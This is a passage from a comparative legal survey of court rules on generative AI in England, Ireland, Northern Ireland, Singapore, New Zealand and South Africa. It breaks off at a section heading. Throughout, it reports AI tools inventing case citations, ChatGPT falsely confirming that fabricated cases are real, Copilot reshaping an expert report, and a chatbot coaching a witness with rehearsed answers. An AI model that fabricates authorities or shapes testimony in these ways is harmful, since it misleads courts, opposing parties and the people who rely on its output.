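In *Cornwall County Council v M*, a family case that Judge Flexman heard in September 2026, an expert gave an incomplete account of her AI use. The council had applied for care orders for three children, and the expert, an independent social worker, had assessed the parents and relatives. The Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026) explains that instructing such an expert takes time and money, and that courts usually give her conclusions considerable weight compared with those of the other social workers in the case.

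She submitted five assessments. The first did not mention AI. In the second, she responded to questions by saying that she had used Microsoft Copilot in a limited way and not for her professional analysis. She said she had reviewed her reports and took full responsibility for them. But later reports contained Copilot's comments on its own drafts. One comment was that the new version was about half as long and "more likely to withstand cross-examination". Another was that the wording "keeps the tone balanced and analytical".

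It seems that she had not read these reports in full before sending them. The comments also cast doubt on her account of limited use. When a tool halves the length of an assessment, it also determines what is left out, and judging what matters about a family is a large part of what the court asks an expert to do. Under the Council's test, it would be hard to argue that Copilot had not influenced the substance.

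The judge saw no significant problem with using Copilot to transcribe conversations or correct grammar and spelling, partly because it is a closed, secure tool. The family courts' practice direction requires experts to account for the part third parties played in compiling a report, and he thought this could apply to AI as well as to people. If he is right, experts in family cases already have a duty to disclose their use of AI, much like the one the Council recommends for civil cases.

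He also discussed the Academy of Experts' *Guidance for Expert Witnesses on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, from January 2026. The possible uses it lists include asking AI to explain a complex concept related to the subject of the report. Here again, it is unclear whether an expert who learns something this way and then writes every sentence herself has let AI influence her report.

Both the judge and the Council's interim report treated transcription as harmless, which may be too generous. Hilborne (2026), in *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, reported that social workers' transcription tools were "impacting the integrity of written documents". The Transparency Project describes the research behind this concern, by the law reform charity JUSTICE. The tools tend to fill gaps in what they record, and social workers don't keep the original audio. A social worker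 giving evidence months later may not recognise the AI's note of her own meeting.

The functional test works better than a list of harmless uses when a transcription tool adds a sentence that nobody said. AI has then generated some of the content, even if the product is marketed as a transcriber. But without the recording, the addition is very hard to show.

In November 2026 a UK judge instructed expert witnesses to be transparent about their use of AI (So, 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*). The instruction is in line with the Council's recommendation. Experts have good reason to disclose AI use before any rule requires it, since an opponent who learns of undeclared use from a stray Copilot comment will raise it in cross-examination.

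### The rape trial that stopped over AI coaching

AI can affect testimony even when it plays no part in a witness statement, as in the Court of Appeal case *R v FGD* (2026). The case concerned a rape trial in which the complainant was the only prosecution witness. After the defence challenged the complainant about where they had been that evening, the complainant went home, searched their cloud storage and produced screenshots. At the defence's request, the judge then ordered a full download of the complainant's phone.

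The download contained two documents, which summarised the complainant's account of the night and listed 24 questions a defence lawyer might ask, with suggested answers. The complainant said they had "put stuff into AI" to prepare for court. The AI's response included a promise to show how "strong and consistent" their account was. English law forbids anyone to coach a witness, because even an honest witness may shift the emphasis of their evidence after learning what would sound better. The trial judge decided that this was coaching, regardless of whether a person or an AI had done it, and that a fair trial was no longer possible, so he stopped the case.

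On 4 June 2026 the Court of Appeal reversed his decision and ordered a retrial. The prosecution accepted that the documents were a form of forbidden coaching, but the court held that the trial could have dealt with them. It gave two main reasons. First, the complainant's main evidence was a recorded police interview, which on the information before the court they had given some years earlier, long before they used AI, so only their answers in cross-examination were open to suspicion. Second, coaching normally happens in private, but here a written record showed everything the AI had suggested, so the jury could read it and decide how far it had affected the answers.

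The second reason is good, but it depends on luck. The documents emerged only because the complainant produced the screenshots and the judge ordered an unusually wide search of the phone. A witness who rehearses with a chatbot by voice, or deletes the conversation, may leave nothing for a jury to read.

The court warned that lawyers and police should firmly discourage all witnesses from using AI to prepare to give evidence, and that in an extreme case a judge might have to consider excluding a witness's evidence. It added that complainants in sexual cases who use AI may expose more of their private lives to investigation, since their conversations with the AI may become relevant.

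The Council's declaration would not have helped here even if it had applied to criminal trials. It covers only what is in a written statement, so a witness can sign it honestly and later practise her answers with a chatbot.

### Forged documents in immigration appeals

Declarations are no use against people who set out to deceive. In October 2026 the Upper Tribunal issued guidance for judges on immigration appeals that may be fraudulent, after examining ten appeals that showed signs of abuse. Rose reports that the tribunal had seen convincing bank statements, money transfer records, residence cards, birth and death certificates and emails that turned out to be fake. The EU Settlement Scheme allows some relatives of European citizens in Britain to stay, and the appellants had typically applied by claiming to be such a relative.

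The forgeries often worked because appellants sent their evidence late, sometimes just before the hearing, and judges allowed appeals without knowing that the Home Office had not received it. Unconnected appellants also shared email addresses. When the tribunal directed appellants to attend and answer the allegations, they often asked to postpone or withdraw the appeal.

The tribunal warned that AI's ability to generate documents could threaten the integrity of the whole appeal system. But it said that suspected AI use is not in itself a sign of fraud, and that AI can properly help people who represent themselves, as almost all of these appellants did. This seems right, because a judge can reject a forged bank statement without knowing what software made it. The surest way to expose a forgery is to give the Home Office the chance to check it.

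### Who has to act on the recommendations

In early December 2026 the Council's recommendations were still only advice. The Civil Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules for the civil courts, would have to draft the practice direction and the declarations for witnesses and experts. The Council wants the legal regulators to consider joint guidance and to ensure that lawyers' training covers responsible AI use. It also recommends that it and the Rule Committee look urgently at guidance for litigants in person. The proposals are unlikely to be forgotten, because Birss was due to become Master of the Rolls, the judge who heads civil justice.

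Even if the committee adopts everything, the new rules will cover only civil cases. *Cornwall* was a family case, *FGD* was a criminal case, and the forged documents appeared in a tribunal, and each of these has its own rules. In *FGD*, the Court of Appeal suggested that the National Police Chiefs' Council, the Crown Prosecution Service and the committee that writes the criminal rules should consider how to regulate AI in criminal cases. For now, a witness in an English civil trial who has used a chatbot on her statement does not have to disclose it unless asked, though the statement should still be in her own words.

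## Ireland and Northern Ireland: the practice directions of 2026

Since 1 September 2026, a practice direction on generative AI has required witnesses in the Irish High Court to make a declaration much like the one the Civil Justice Council wants in England. Northern Ireland, which belongs to the United Kingdom but has its own courts, issued a direction on 23 November that takes effect on 6 January 2027. Both are common-law jurisdictions, and their judges had three years of other courts' rules to study before writing their own.

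### The Irish cases behind the rules

*Where two worlds collide* (Campbell and Gillan, 2026) describes two Irish cases in which Mr Justice Nolan raised the possibility that people without lawyers had used generative AI in their court papers. In *Coulston v Elliott*, a litigant could not explain a new legal argument in the submissions and said that a friend had prepared them. Nolan thought it highly likely that either someone had posed as a lawyer or a generative AI program had written the argument. In *Reddan v An Bord Pleanála*, a case against the planning board, he remarked that one unfamiliar expression sounded like ChatGPT. He made no finding of AI use in either case, and an odd phrase would have been weak evidence for one.

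The first clear case came in March 2026, in an appeal by Gemma O'Doherty, who had no lawyer. She used AI to prepare her written submissions, which cited judgments that do not exist. James Guerin, a brother of the late journalist Veronica Guerin, had sued O'Doherty for defamation over things she published in July 2019. The jury could not agree at the first trial, and the court directed a retrial. O'Doherty asked the High Court to strike out the claim, lost, and appealed.

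In *Guerin v O'Doherty* (2026), the Court of Appeal dismissed Gemma O'Doherty's appeal. Ms Justice Caroline Costello, the court's president, wrote that O'Doherty had apparently not checked whether the cases she cited existed or supported her points, and had not told Guerin's solicitors that she had used AI. The Journal reported that the solicitors had tried "fruitlessly" to find the cases. The Irish Examiner's *Judge reveals Gemma O'Doherty used AI to prepare legal case* reported that Costello did not believe O'Doherty had meant to mislead the court or knew the cases were fictional. Costello also took into account that nobody had yet published guidance for litigants in person.

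Costello then said that, in future, parties may use AI for legal research but must establish for themselves that each case is genuine and at least arguably supports the point. She added that they should expressly tell the court and the other parties that they used AI.

### What the Irish directions require

David Barniville, the president of the High Court, issued Practice Direction HC 142 on 29 July 2026. Costello issued a matching direction, CA 16, on 11 August so that the same provisions apply on appeal. Both took effect on 1 September. The Circuit Court, one level below the High Court, has its own direction, CC 34, which also covers criminal cases.

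HC 142 applies to every document used in civil proceedings in the High Court, including those prepared after 1 September for cases that began earlier. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's guide, *Practice Direction HC142* (2026), the direction binds parties, lawyers, witnesses, experts and non-parties whom the court orders to produce documents. Litigants in person have the same duties of accuracy and candour as everyone else.

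HC 142 requires anyone who uses generative AI to verify that its output is current, complete, accurate and relevant, and a human must control the checking. Confirmation from the same AI tool or another one does not count, much as Australian rules bar checking AI output with AI alone. Users may, however, check output against an original source stored inside an AI product. For example, a solicitor whose research software displays the full text of a judgment can check a quotation there, but cannot rely on the software's summary of the judgment.

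HC 142 requires anyone who writes submissions to check every authority, citation and quotation against authoritative sources. It does not require the writer to sign anything confirming the checks, whereas Ontario and England's Upper Tribunal require certificates.

### From general disclosure to disclosure on request

*Guerin* seemed to create a general duty to disclose AI research. Civil Litigation Brief's *Guidance for those using artificial intelligence to carry out legal research* (2026), an English blog post, said that a party in the Irish courts must disclose AI use. Mondaq's *Apparent obligation on litigation parties to disclose use of AI* noted that this put an extra burden on lawyers, who already had professional guidelines. Three months earlier, the Law Society of Ireland had published guidance under which solicitors had no general duty to tell clients or other solicitors about their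 use of AI.

Four months after the judgment, HC 142 adopted most of Costello's guidelines but not the one on disclosure. Under HC 142, using generative AI in a document does not in itself require disclosure, but the court may direct a party to reveal whether and how they used it, and everyone should be able to answer. Costello's direction for the Court of Appeal also requires disclosure only when the court directs it, so a party who follows it has little reason to worry about the earlier passage in *Guerin*.

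Some Irish tribunals ask for more. Campbell and Gillan conclude that the duty depends on both the document and the forum.

| Forum | Disclosure of AI use in written submissions |
|---|---|
| High Court and Court of Appeal | Only if the court directs it |
| International Protection Appeals Tribunal, which hears asylum appeals | Required, even if AI prepared only part of them |
| Workplace Relations Commission, which handles employment disputes | Parties should be open about AI use where appropriate |
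| Labour Court | Parties may wish to mention it |

A general duty might have helped Guerin's solicitors by giving them a reason to suspect the citations before they spent time looking for them. But it would have worked only if O'Doherty had known about it and obeyed it, and Canada's Federal Court has found that very few people do.

### Evidence in the Irish High Court

HC 142 is stricter about evidence than about argument. A witness must declare in one of the opening paragraphs of an affidavit or witness statement that generative AI did not generate its substantive content, "including by way of altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" the evidence. The New South Wales ban uses the same five verbs. The witness must also declare that the document reflects their own knowledge, recollection and evidence. The court can excuse a witness from the declaration. The Supreme Court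 of Ireland's plain-language *Guidance on using AI in court proceedings* prints the full text.

A witness may use AI for formatting and spell-checking, but not to rephrase evidence. Suppose a tenant who speaks English as a second language writes an affidavit about a broken boiler and asks a chatbot to make it sound more formal. Even if every fact stays the same, the chatbot has rephrased her evidence, so she cannot honestly sign the affidavit. The rule will be hardest on people like her, who benefit most from help with wording and may have no solicitor to provide it.

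The Irish declaration is clearer than the English proposal, which would require a witness to declare that AI had not "influenced" the substance of the statement. An Irish witness who has looked at an AI-made timeline before writing her statement can still truthfully say that AI generated none of the statement.

Experts make a similar declaration, but they may use AI if they disclose the nature and extent of the use. Unlike experts in New South Wales, they don't need the court's permission. They must disclose using AI to draft, analyse information or generate substantive content. Under that rule, the social worker in *Cornwall*, whose reports contained Copilot's comments about shortening them, would have had to disclose that Copilot shortened them.

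If a court order or undertaking restricts the use of information, people must also not enter it into an AI tool that creates a risk of disclosure. The direction warns that they could lose legal privilege by entering information into a tool that is not private.

### How parties must correct errors

HC 142 includes a procedure for dealing with mistakes. A party who sees a possible inaccuracy in the other side's document, whether or not AI caused it, should first raise it with that side. If that side does not respond adequately within a reasonable time, the party should tell the court. A party who finds an error in their own document must tell the court and the other parties without delay, explain it, and supply a clean copy and a marked-up one. That party pays for the correction unless the court orders otherwise.

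This procedure seems to be the most original part of the Irish direction. It addresses silence about invented citations, which made several foreign cases worse. If the Canadian government's lawyers noticed the invented cases in *Hussein*, they never told the court. In *Ayinde*, the council did ask about the missing cases, and the law centre called them "cosmetic errors". Under HC 142, the council would have had clear instructions to go to the court next. The procedure still relies on somebody reading the citations, which is less likely if neither side has a lawyer.

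The court can penalise a breach by ordering costs, disregarding the document or striking out a claim or defence. It may also order lawyers to pay costs personally or refer them to the Legal Services Regulatory Authority.

### Northern Ireland's Practice Direction 06/2026

Dame Siobhan Keegan, Lady Chief Justice of Northern Ireland, signed the direction on 23 November. Irish Legal News' *NI: Lady Chief Justice issues practice direction* reported its contents the next day. The direction applies to civil cases at every level from the Magistrates' Courts to the Court of Appeal, including cases already under way, but not to tribunals. It binds the same wide range of people as HC 142.

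Its "fundamental principle" is that whoever "signs, files, verifies, adopts or relies upon" the material is responsible for it, and that using AI does not reduce or transfer that responsibility. The list of verbs is useful because several people often handle one document. In *Al-Haroun*, the client did the research that produced 18 non-existent cases, but the solicitor adopted and filed it, so the principle would plainly cover him.

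Anyone who relies on material generated "wholly or partly" by AI must first have it independently reviewed and verified. Checking it with another AI system is not enough. Users should understand the risks of hallucination, bias and breaches of confidentiality. Nobody may put fabricated or deepfake material before the court.

The court may order a party, witness, expert or lawyer to disclose whether and how far they used AI, and whether anyone verified the result. It can do so when it considers this necessary for the fair disposal of the case or the proper administration of justice. The question about verification is a good addition because people may be able to answer it even if they do not realise they used AI. In England, the immigration adviser in *UK* denied using AI because he did not realise that his search results had come from it, but he would have known whether he had read the judgment.

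If a person breaches the direction, the court may reject their documents, exclude their evidence, or make a costs order against them. It may also refer a lawyer to the professional regulator.

Most of these rules had precedents abroad:

| Feature of both sets of directions | Older rule with the same feature |
|---|---|
| AI cannot verify AI output | Victoria |
| Disclosure of AI use in legal argument only when the court directs it | Federal Court of Australia; Victoria |
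| A declaration from witnesses | New South Wales |
| Experts may use AI without prior permission | Federal Court of Australia |

Ireland and Northern Ireland adopted a less familiar combination of rules. Like New South Wales, both required a witness declaration, but they left experts and advocates freer. New South Wales also banned unapproved AI in expert reports and required written verification in AI-assisted submissions.

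### Keers's criticism

John Keers, a barrister, welcomes much of the Northern Irish direction, which does not ban AI or require permission to use it, and accepts that AI can cut costs and improve access to justice. But in *Where the burden falls, Northern Ireland’s new AI Practice Direction*, published on 1 December 2026, he argues that it needs clearer rules and more practical support for court users, especially litigants in person, who have the same duties as everyone else but may lack the means to meet them.

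He also points out that the direction expressly requires people who prepare pleadings and submissions to verify them, while the new declarations apply to witnesses and experts. This division makes sense for a represented party, because the lawyer who wrote the argument risks a regulatory referral if it is wrong. A litigant in person usually does all of these jobs. She may draft her legal argument with a chatbot if she checks it, but she must make a declaration about AI for her own affidavit. She has to work out which rules apply to each document without a lawyer's help.

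The word "independently" gives her some reason to be confused. It could mean that someone other than the author must check the material, or only that a person must check it without relying on AI. The second reading is more likely, since a litigant in person often has nobody else to ask, but she can't be sure.

Keers's objection to equal duties is weaker. An invented case wastes the other side's time whoever files it, as Guerin's solicitors found. The penalties are also discretionary, so a judge can treat a confused litigant more gently than a careless barrister. Queensland asks people without lawyers only to "endeavour" to get references right, but it is hard to see what that would change for somebody who did not check at all.

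His case for practical support is much stronger. Costello was lenient with O'Doherty partly because there was no guidance for people in her position. Once a court publishes a direction, litigants can no longer use that excuse, even if they have never heard of the direction. For this reason, Campbell and Gillan expect Irish courts to be less forgiving.

Ireland's plain-language guide helps by telling people that a chatbot is not a lawyer, that they should get copies of every case it mentions, and that AI may confirm something false. Unlike the notice from Canada's Federal Court, the guide does not name a free database where they could find those cases. It also suggests checking with a lawyer "if possible", but many readers won't be able to do so.

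A short certificate might do more than a guide. O'Doherty's false citations were in written submissions, where neither set of directions requires a declaration. Yukon makes self-represented litigants certify that the law they cite is authentic, so they learn of the duty from a document they have to sign. In Northern Ireland, people who began a case in 2025 without a lawyer will have new duties from 6 January, but they won't learn of them from anything they have to sign with their written arguments.

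## Singapore and New Zealand: disclosure when the court asks

In New Zealand and Singapore, people may use generative AI for court documents without disclosing it unless a judge asks. New Zealand's judges published their guidelines in December 2023 and Singapore's guide took effect in October 2024, both before Northern Ireland's courts gained a similar power to order disclosure. Singapore's rules are fuller, and its High Court has explained in two detailed judgments what happens to lawyers who cite invented cases.

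### What Singapore's guide covers

On 23 September 2024, the registrar of Singapore's Supreme Court issued Registrar's Circular No. 1 of 2024, with the *Guide on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools by Court Users* attached. The State Courts and the Family Justice Courts adopted the same guide through their own circulars, so it applies in both civil and criminal cases, from the small claims tribunals upwards. "Court users" include lawyers, prosecutors, witnesses and people who represent themselves. The guide covers images, recordings and data as well as written documents, but not tools that only correct spelling or grammar.

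The court calls its stance on AI "neutral". It doesn't prohibit using AI to prepare documents, and it requires no declaration in advance because the user is responsible for the content either way. This reasoning works better for legal argument than for evidence, where the judge needs to know whether the words are the witness's own.

Users must check that each source exists and supports the point, and that quotations are accurate and correctly attributed. They cannot use one AI tool to confirm what another produced. For people without lawyers, the guide lists two free official websites, one for judgments and one for legislation.

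Users must also be ready to identify the passages that contain AI content and explain how they verified them. If the court has grounds to believe that someone used AI, it can ask them to say whether they did and to declare that their documents comply with the guide. It can require the answer in an affidavit, so a false denial is a lie under oath. Penalties for breaking the guide include costs, which lawyers may have to pay personally, and disciplinary action against lawyers. The court can also disregard the document or give it less weight.

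The Singapore Courts' *Registrar's Circulars* page still listed the 2024 guide in May 2026. The Ministry of Law published a separate guide for the legal sector on 6 March 2026, according to Umakanth in *Singapore's Guide on Generative AI in the Legal Sector*.

### First drafts of affidavits

Under Singapore's guide, court users may not use AI to generate, fabricate, embellish, strengthen or dilute evidence. They may use it to write a "first-cut draft" of an affidavit or statement if they follow the rest of the guide.

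New South Wales and Singapore both forbid using generative AI to embellish, strengthen or dilute a witness's evidence, but only New South Wales also forbids using it to rephrase that evidence. A delivery driver who gives a chatbot his notes about a collision and asks for a draft affidavit would break the New South Wales rule even if the draft were perfect, while in Singapore he may correct the draft and swear it.

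His evidence may sound firmer in the draft than in his notes, and he may not notice. The duty to check for accuracy covers this, but the other side gets no declaration that a chatbot wrote the first version.

In a family court case decided on 30 June 2026, a man representing himself applied for a protection order against his wife and cited a case that does not exist, as Chua (2026) reported in *Man cites fake case in Singapore lawsuit*. Magistrate Soh Kian Peng asked which AI tools he had used and how. The man replied that he had used AI only for blank templates and first drafts, which he then revised, and never to create or alter evidence.

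If that was true, the guide allowed it. But the man's answer did not settle how he had used AI, so Soh, the magistrate, had to judge from the statements themselves. He noticed that the man had prepared them quickly and that they switched between the first and third person, and he did not rely on them. He also had reason to doubt the man, who claimed to be severely malnourished but testified that he had carried 15kg of flour home over 1.2km. Soh dismissed the application and ordered the man to pay his wife S$10,000 in costs.

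### *Tajudin v Suriaya*: a "placeholder" case

Singapore's first reported decision about a lawyer citing a fictitious case is the High Court's *Tajudin bin Gulam Rasul and another v Suriaya bte Haja Mohideen* (2025). The claimants had won by default because the defendant had not filed a notice saying whether she would contest the claim. She applied to set the judgment aside. The claimants' lawyer expected her to argue that the claim involved illegal moneylending, so on 1 June 2025 he filed submissions citing a case as authority that occasional loans between acquaintances don't count as moneylending. The case's name was invented, and its number belonged to an unrelated case.

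Singapore already had a rule that should have exposed this. Lawyers must file a bundle containing a copy of every authority they cite, which is impossible when a judgment does not exist. The bundle that the claimants' lawyer filed on 2 June left out the case. Two days later Assistant Registrar Tan Yu Qing, the judicial officer hearing the application, directed both sides to make sure their bundles were complete, but the claimants' lawyer still did nothing about the missing case. On 18 July the defendant's lawyer emailed him to say that he could not find it.

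His explanation then changed several times:

| Date in 2025 | What the claimants' lawyer told the court |
|---|---|
| 21 July, in a letter | He had amended his submissions because of "typographical errors", and had cited a case incorrectly |
| 22 July, at the hearing | The case was "wrongly cited" |
| 22 July, when Tan pressed him | The case did not exist, and a junior lawyer had done the original work |
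| 31 July, when the parties argued about costs | It was a "placeholder", and the junior "would have run this through an AI app" |

Tan criticised the lawyer for filing an incomplete bundle and for failing to check the citation, which a simple search of LawNet, a legal research database, would have exposed. She did not fault the use of AI, which the guide permits. Her gravest concern was his lack of candour. She gave no weight to his account of the junior lawyer, because he offered no evidence for it and had a duty to supervise the junior anyway.

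She also held it against him that he had not volunteered that AI produced the case. The guide doesn't require anyone to declare AI use in advance, but once an opponent has found a fake case, waiting for the judge to ask about AI makes things worse.

Tan ordered him to pay the defendant S$800 personally, although his clients had defeated the defendant's application. The sum was small because such orders are mainly meant to compensate the other side. The fake case supported an uncontroversial point, and the defendant had dropped the moneylending argument. Tan also directed both lawyers to give their clients a copy of her directions, so the claimants would learn what their lawyer had done.

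According to Tan, if a lawyer finds and corrects a fake case before the other side has spent anything on it, there is no basis for a personal costs order. This gives lawyers a good reason to recheck their citations after filing.

### Two solicitors who could not say where the cases came from

The next Singapore High Court judge to consider the problem imposed a much larger penalty, in *Tan Hai Peng Micheal and another v Tan Cheong Joo and another*, decided on 6 March 2026. A dead man's sons had sued four brothers and their company over unpaid loans. The four brothers' closing submissions cited two fictitious cases. One combined a real case's name with another case's reference, and the other was wholly invented. The sons' lawyers found both and reported them to the court in August 2025.

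The court wrote to the brothers' solicitor several times. He eventually agreed that the cases were false and said that a second solicitor, engaged to help him, had supplied them. The second solicitor blamed a paralegal who had since left his firm and did not answer his messages. He said he had told his staff not to use ChatGPT or any other AI tool.

Seven months after the claimants reported the cases, neither solicitor could say whether AI had produced them. Justice S Mohan thought it most likely had, but held that the answer was "immaterial" because lawyers must verify every authority, whatever its source. He still treated the solicitors' ignorance as evidence of poor diligence and lax supervision.

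The solicitors offered S$1,500 between them and asked to resolve the matter privately. Mohan refused. He ordered each of them to pay S$5,000 and forbade them to pass the cost on to their clients. Each paid more than six times as much as the lawyer in *Tajudin*, although Mohan accepted that they, unlike that lawyer, had not tried to evade responsibility. The main difference was that their fake cases concerned who had to prove that the lender was exempt from the moneylending law, an issue that could have decided the case. Mohan also put more weight on punishment than Tan had. He warned that future cases might lead to disciplinary action.

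Singapore's judges have also found invented cases in filings by people without lawyers. A man seeking a protection order against his ex-wife cited 14 of them, according to Stomp's *Man writes submission with ChatGPT, cites 14 fictitious cases*. He admitted using ChatGPT when the magistrate questioned him, and said he had not known the guide existed.

### New Zealand's three sets of guidelines

New Zealand's judges wrote separate guidelines for lawyers, for non-lawyers, and for judges and their staff. The Courts of New Zealand's *Guidelines for Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Courts and Tribunals* (7 December 2023) apply from the Supreme Court down to bodies such as the Tenancy Tribunal. In the courts' media release, *Judiciary Publishes Guidelines for Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Courts* (2023), Chief Justice Dame Helen Winkelmann said that responsible use of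 AI could improve access to justice.

The version for lawyers reminds them of their existing duties. An "appropriately qualified person" should check everything a chatbot produces before anyone relies on it in court. Lawyers need not disclose their use of a chatbot unless the court asks. The stated reason is that anyone who has followed the guidelines has already dealt with the main risks. But the filings that courts worry about come from people who have not followed the guidelines, and a judge cannot identify those filings until somebody finds a mistake.

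Courts of New Zealand's version for non-lawyers covers litigants in person and McKenzie friends, who sit with an unrepresented person in court to help. Courts of New Zealand advises them not to use a chatbot as their only or main source of legal information, and links to free legal resources. They may use one to organise facts, suggest headings and improve grammar, tone and style. Like lawyers, they need to disclose this only if asked. None of the three versions of the guidance has a special rule for affidavits or witness statements, so whether a chatbot may reword a witness's evidence falls under the general duty to be accurate.

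The Courts of New Zealand guidelines for judges list "red flags", such as American spelling, that may prompt a judge to ask about AI use. Most also appear in the English guidance, but New Zealand adds a case where two parties cite different bodies of case law on the same issue. As in England, a judge may ask litigants without a lawyer whether they used AI and what checks, if any, they made. Judges need not disclose their own use of chatbots, but the guidelines do not recommend using them for legal analysis.

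In July 2026 the Courts of New Zealand website still listed only the 2023 versions, which refer to Google Bard and Bing Chat, names that both companies have since dropped. A few months earlier, the Supreme Court had relied on the version for non-lawyers in *Jones v Family Court at Whangārei* (2026). A father in a dispute over the care of a child had cited several real case names with the wrong references. The judges warned that relying on false citations may, in serious cases, amount to obstruction of justice or contempt.

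Three months later the same three judges repeated the warning in the Supreme Court of New Zealand's *Chen v Goodmore Investments (NZ) Ltd* (2026), a dispute over property loans. One of the borrower's invented cases carried the citation of one of the Supreme Court's own 2023 judgments. The judges said such misuse might justify a costs sanction but did not impose one. The litigants in both cases paid ordinary costs because they lost. The court did not record asking either litigant about AI, and it had little need to, since it could see that the cases were wrong.

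### What a court gains and loses by waiting to ask

Courts that ask about AI only when a concern arises don't have to decide in advance which uses lawyers must disclose. Canada's Federal Court had to work out when a chatbot becomes a co-author, but a Singapore judge can ask about a single doubtful paragraph. Waiting also spares careful users the extra scrutiny that an honest declaration can attract, and that scrutiny seems to be one reason Canadian lawyers rarely make declarations. An answer to a direct question, on oath if necessary, is also harder to treat as a formality than a standard sentence on the first page.

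The drawback is that somebody has to notice a problem first. In both Singapore cases the opposing lawyers did, after having to search for judgments that did not exist. Opposing counsel also noticed apparently non-existent cases in a New Zealand memorandum of September 2024, according to a decision quoted by Thomson Reuters. The memorandum's author had not disclosed using AI. In *Jones* neither parent had a lawyer, so the judges may have been the only people in the case able to recognise a wrong reference.

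Red flags will also become less useful as the tools improve. New Zealand's list describes the output of a 2023 chatbot, and a current one with a search tool can cite real cases in local spelling while misstating what the judges decided. AI-written evidence is even harder to notice. Soh suspected the husband's statements partly because they switched between "I" and "he", and better-written statements would have given him less reason to ask.

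The answer may no longer be available when a judge asks, as Mohan found when the paralegal had gone. Singapore expects users to be able to identify AI passages, but neither its guide nor New Zealand's guidelines tell them to keep their prompts or drafts. Requiring them to keep those records until the case ends would give the judge something to examine besides a lawyer's memory, without adding to what parties file.

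## South Africa: control through judgments without court rules

South Africa's courts have no published rules on what lawyers, witnesses or litigants may do with generative AI, whereas Singapore and New Zealand tell people in advance that a judge may ask about it. South African lawyers have to work out from judgments what the courts expect, and nearly all of those judgments concern invented cases. South African law mixes Roman-Dutch and English elements, but its judges follow earlier judgments as English judges do, so a fabricated citation does the same damage there as in England.

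The lawyers in these cases are either attorneys, who deal with clients and prepare cases much like English solicitors, or advocates, who argue in court like barristers. The Legal Practice Council regulates both. Under article 16(1) of the Code of Judicial Conduct, a judge who has clear and reliable evidence of a lawyer's serious misconduct or gross incompetence must report it to the professional body.

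### *Parker v Forsyth*: a list that went only to the other side

The earliest of the cases, a defamation claim in the Johannesburg Regional Court, dates from 2023. According to the University of Oxford's *South Africa* (2026), a guide to AI in the country's justice system, Parker's lawyers sent the other side a list of cases that supposedly helped their client. By the hearing, they had admitted that nobody could obtain the cases and that ChatGPT had produced them.

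The court criticised the lawyers' "undue faith" in the chatbot's research and called them "overzealous and careless". But it accepted that they had not meant to mislead it, because they had sent the list only to their opponents. It did not order punitive costs or refer them to the Council.

The distinction is fair when the question is whether someone lied to a judge. It is less useful to opponents, who can waste as many hours as a judge on a list of fictitious cases.

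### *Mavundla*: two real cases out of nine

In *Mavundla v MEC*, lawyers cited invented cases in the High Court. Their client, a KwaZulu-Natal mayor disputing his suspension, had won a temporary order against the municipality. Judge Elsja-Marie Bezuidenhout later discharged the order, and the mayor asked for leave to appeal. His lawyers cited nine cases to show that she had got the law wrong.

The judge could not find one of the cited cases in the official law reports, so she asked two of the court's researchers to look up all nine. Only two existed, and one of those had the wrong reference. The matter took up two more hearings in September 2024, according to GroundUp's *Lawyers in deep trouble for using AI to draft court papers*.

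The advocate said a trainee at the attorneys' firm had given her the references, and that she had not looked at the cases because she was "overbooked". The judge summoned the trainee, who had drafted the notice of appeal. The trainee said she had found the cases in law journals through her university's portal, but could not name a journal, and she denied using ChatGPT. The judge sent the attorneys to the court library. The firm's owner came back without copies, saying the librarian wanted him to pay for them. Given another chance, he said he was an "elderly practitioner" who had tried his best with Google. He also suggested that the opposing advocate was equally to blame for not checking the citations.

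Bezuidenhout herself entered one of the suspect citations into ChatGPT, which falsely said that the case existed and was relevant. It also said that a second case was real and named the judge who had supposedly decided it. *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* (Mawson, 2026) quotes her conclusion that relying on AI for legal research is "irresponsible and downright unprofessional".

The judge never established where the cases came from, though she thought AI was the likely source, and she had "serious doubts" about the trainee's account. She did not need to settle either point, because lawyers breach their duty to the court if they mislead it, whether negligently or deliberately. Ignorance of AI's risks does not excuse them, according to a summary of the judgment by the law firm Michalsons.

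On 8 January 2025 she refused leave to appeal and ordered the firm, rather than the client, to pay the costs of the two extra hearings. She sent the judgment to the Legal Practice Council and urged it to get a recording of the whole proceedings, including what people had said before she entered the courtroom.

Writing on TechCentral, the law lecturers Jacques Matthee and Grey Stopforth call *Mavundla* a turning point, after which courts began to lose patience. They may be right, but *Parker* and *Mavundla* also differ on their facts. Parker's lawyers had admitted using ChatGPT by the time of the hearing. Mavundla's lawyers included nonexistent cases in their court filings and offered a new excuse each time Bezuidenhout asked, and she considered their conduct "significantly more serious".

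### *Northbound*: a legal tool, invented cases and a client who won

Five months later, invented cases appeared in an urgent commercial dispute in Johannesburg. Northbound Processing had bought a business that refines gold-bearing waste from mines. The regulator had issued Northbound a refining licence but would not hand it over because companies connected to the seller disputed the sale. The regulator did not oppose Northbound's court application and said it would obey any order.

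In *Northbound Processing (Pty) Ltd v South African Diamond and Precious Metals Regulator* (2025), Acting Judge Smit noticed while drafting his judgment that two of the cases in Northbound's heads of argument did not exist, and he asked the parties to explain. The junior advocate replied that somebody had filed the wrong version and that short-form citations had caused confusion, and he sent a corrected version. The opposing attorney pointed out that this version contained two more wrong citations.

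Smit then asked whether these were AI hallucinations. The junior said they appeared to be. Under severe time pressure, and after a colleague had fallen ill, he had used a subscription tool called Legal Genius, whose provider claimed it was "exclusively trained on South African legal judgments and legislation". Even if this was true, a model trained only on real judgments can still invent one.

He accepted full responsibility but argued that the case was unlike *Mavundla* because the senior advocate had not used the invented cases in oral argument and nobody had been harmed. The senior advocate added that the legal points were too well established to need supporting cases. Smit disagreed with both. He wrote that judges often rely more on written than oral argument, and that the invented cases could have decided the dispute if they had been real.

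He accepted that nobody had intended to deceive him, but held that negligence of this kind can gravely damage the administration of justice and may, in some circumstances, amount to serious professional misconduct. That classification matters because article 16(1) covers only serious misconduct and gross incompetence. He referred Northbound's legal practitioners to the Council, but did not order them to pay anything.

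Northbound still got its licence. Smit read the Precious Metals Act and its regulations himself and found nothing that let the regulator withhold a licence it had already decided to issue. He granted an interim order, struck a counter-application from the list, and ordered the opposing companies to pay Northbound's costs of it. The invented cases therefore neither helped nor harmed the client, which seems right, since the client probably had no way to spot them.

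### Why the judges blamed seniors as well

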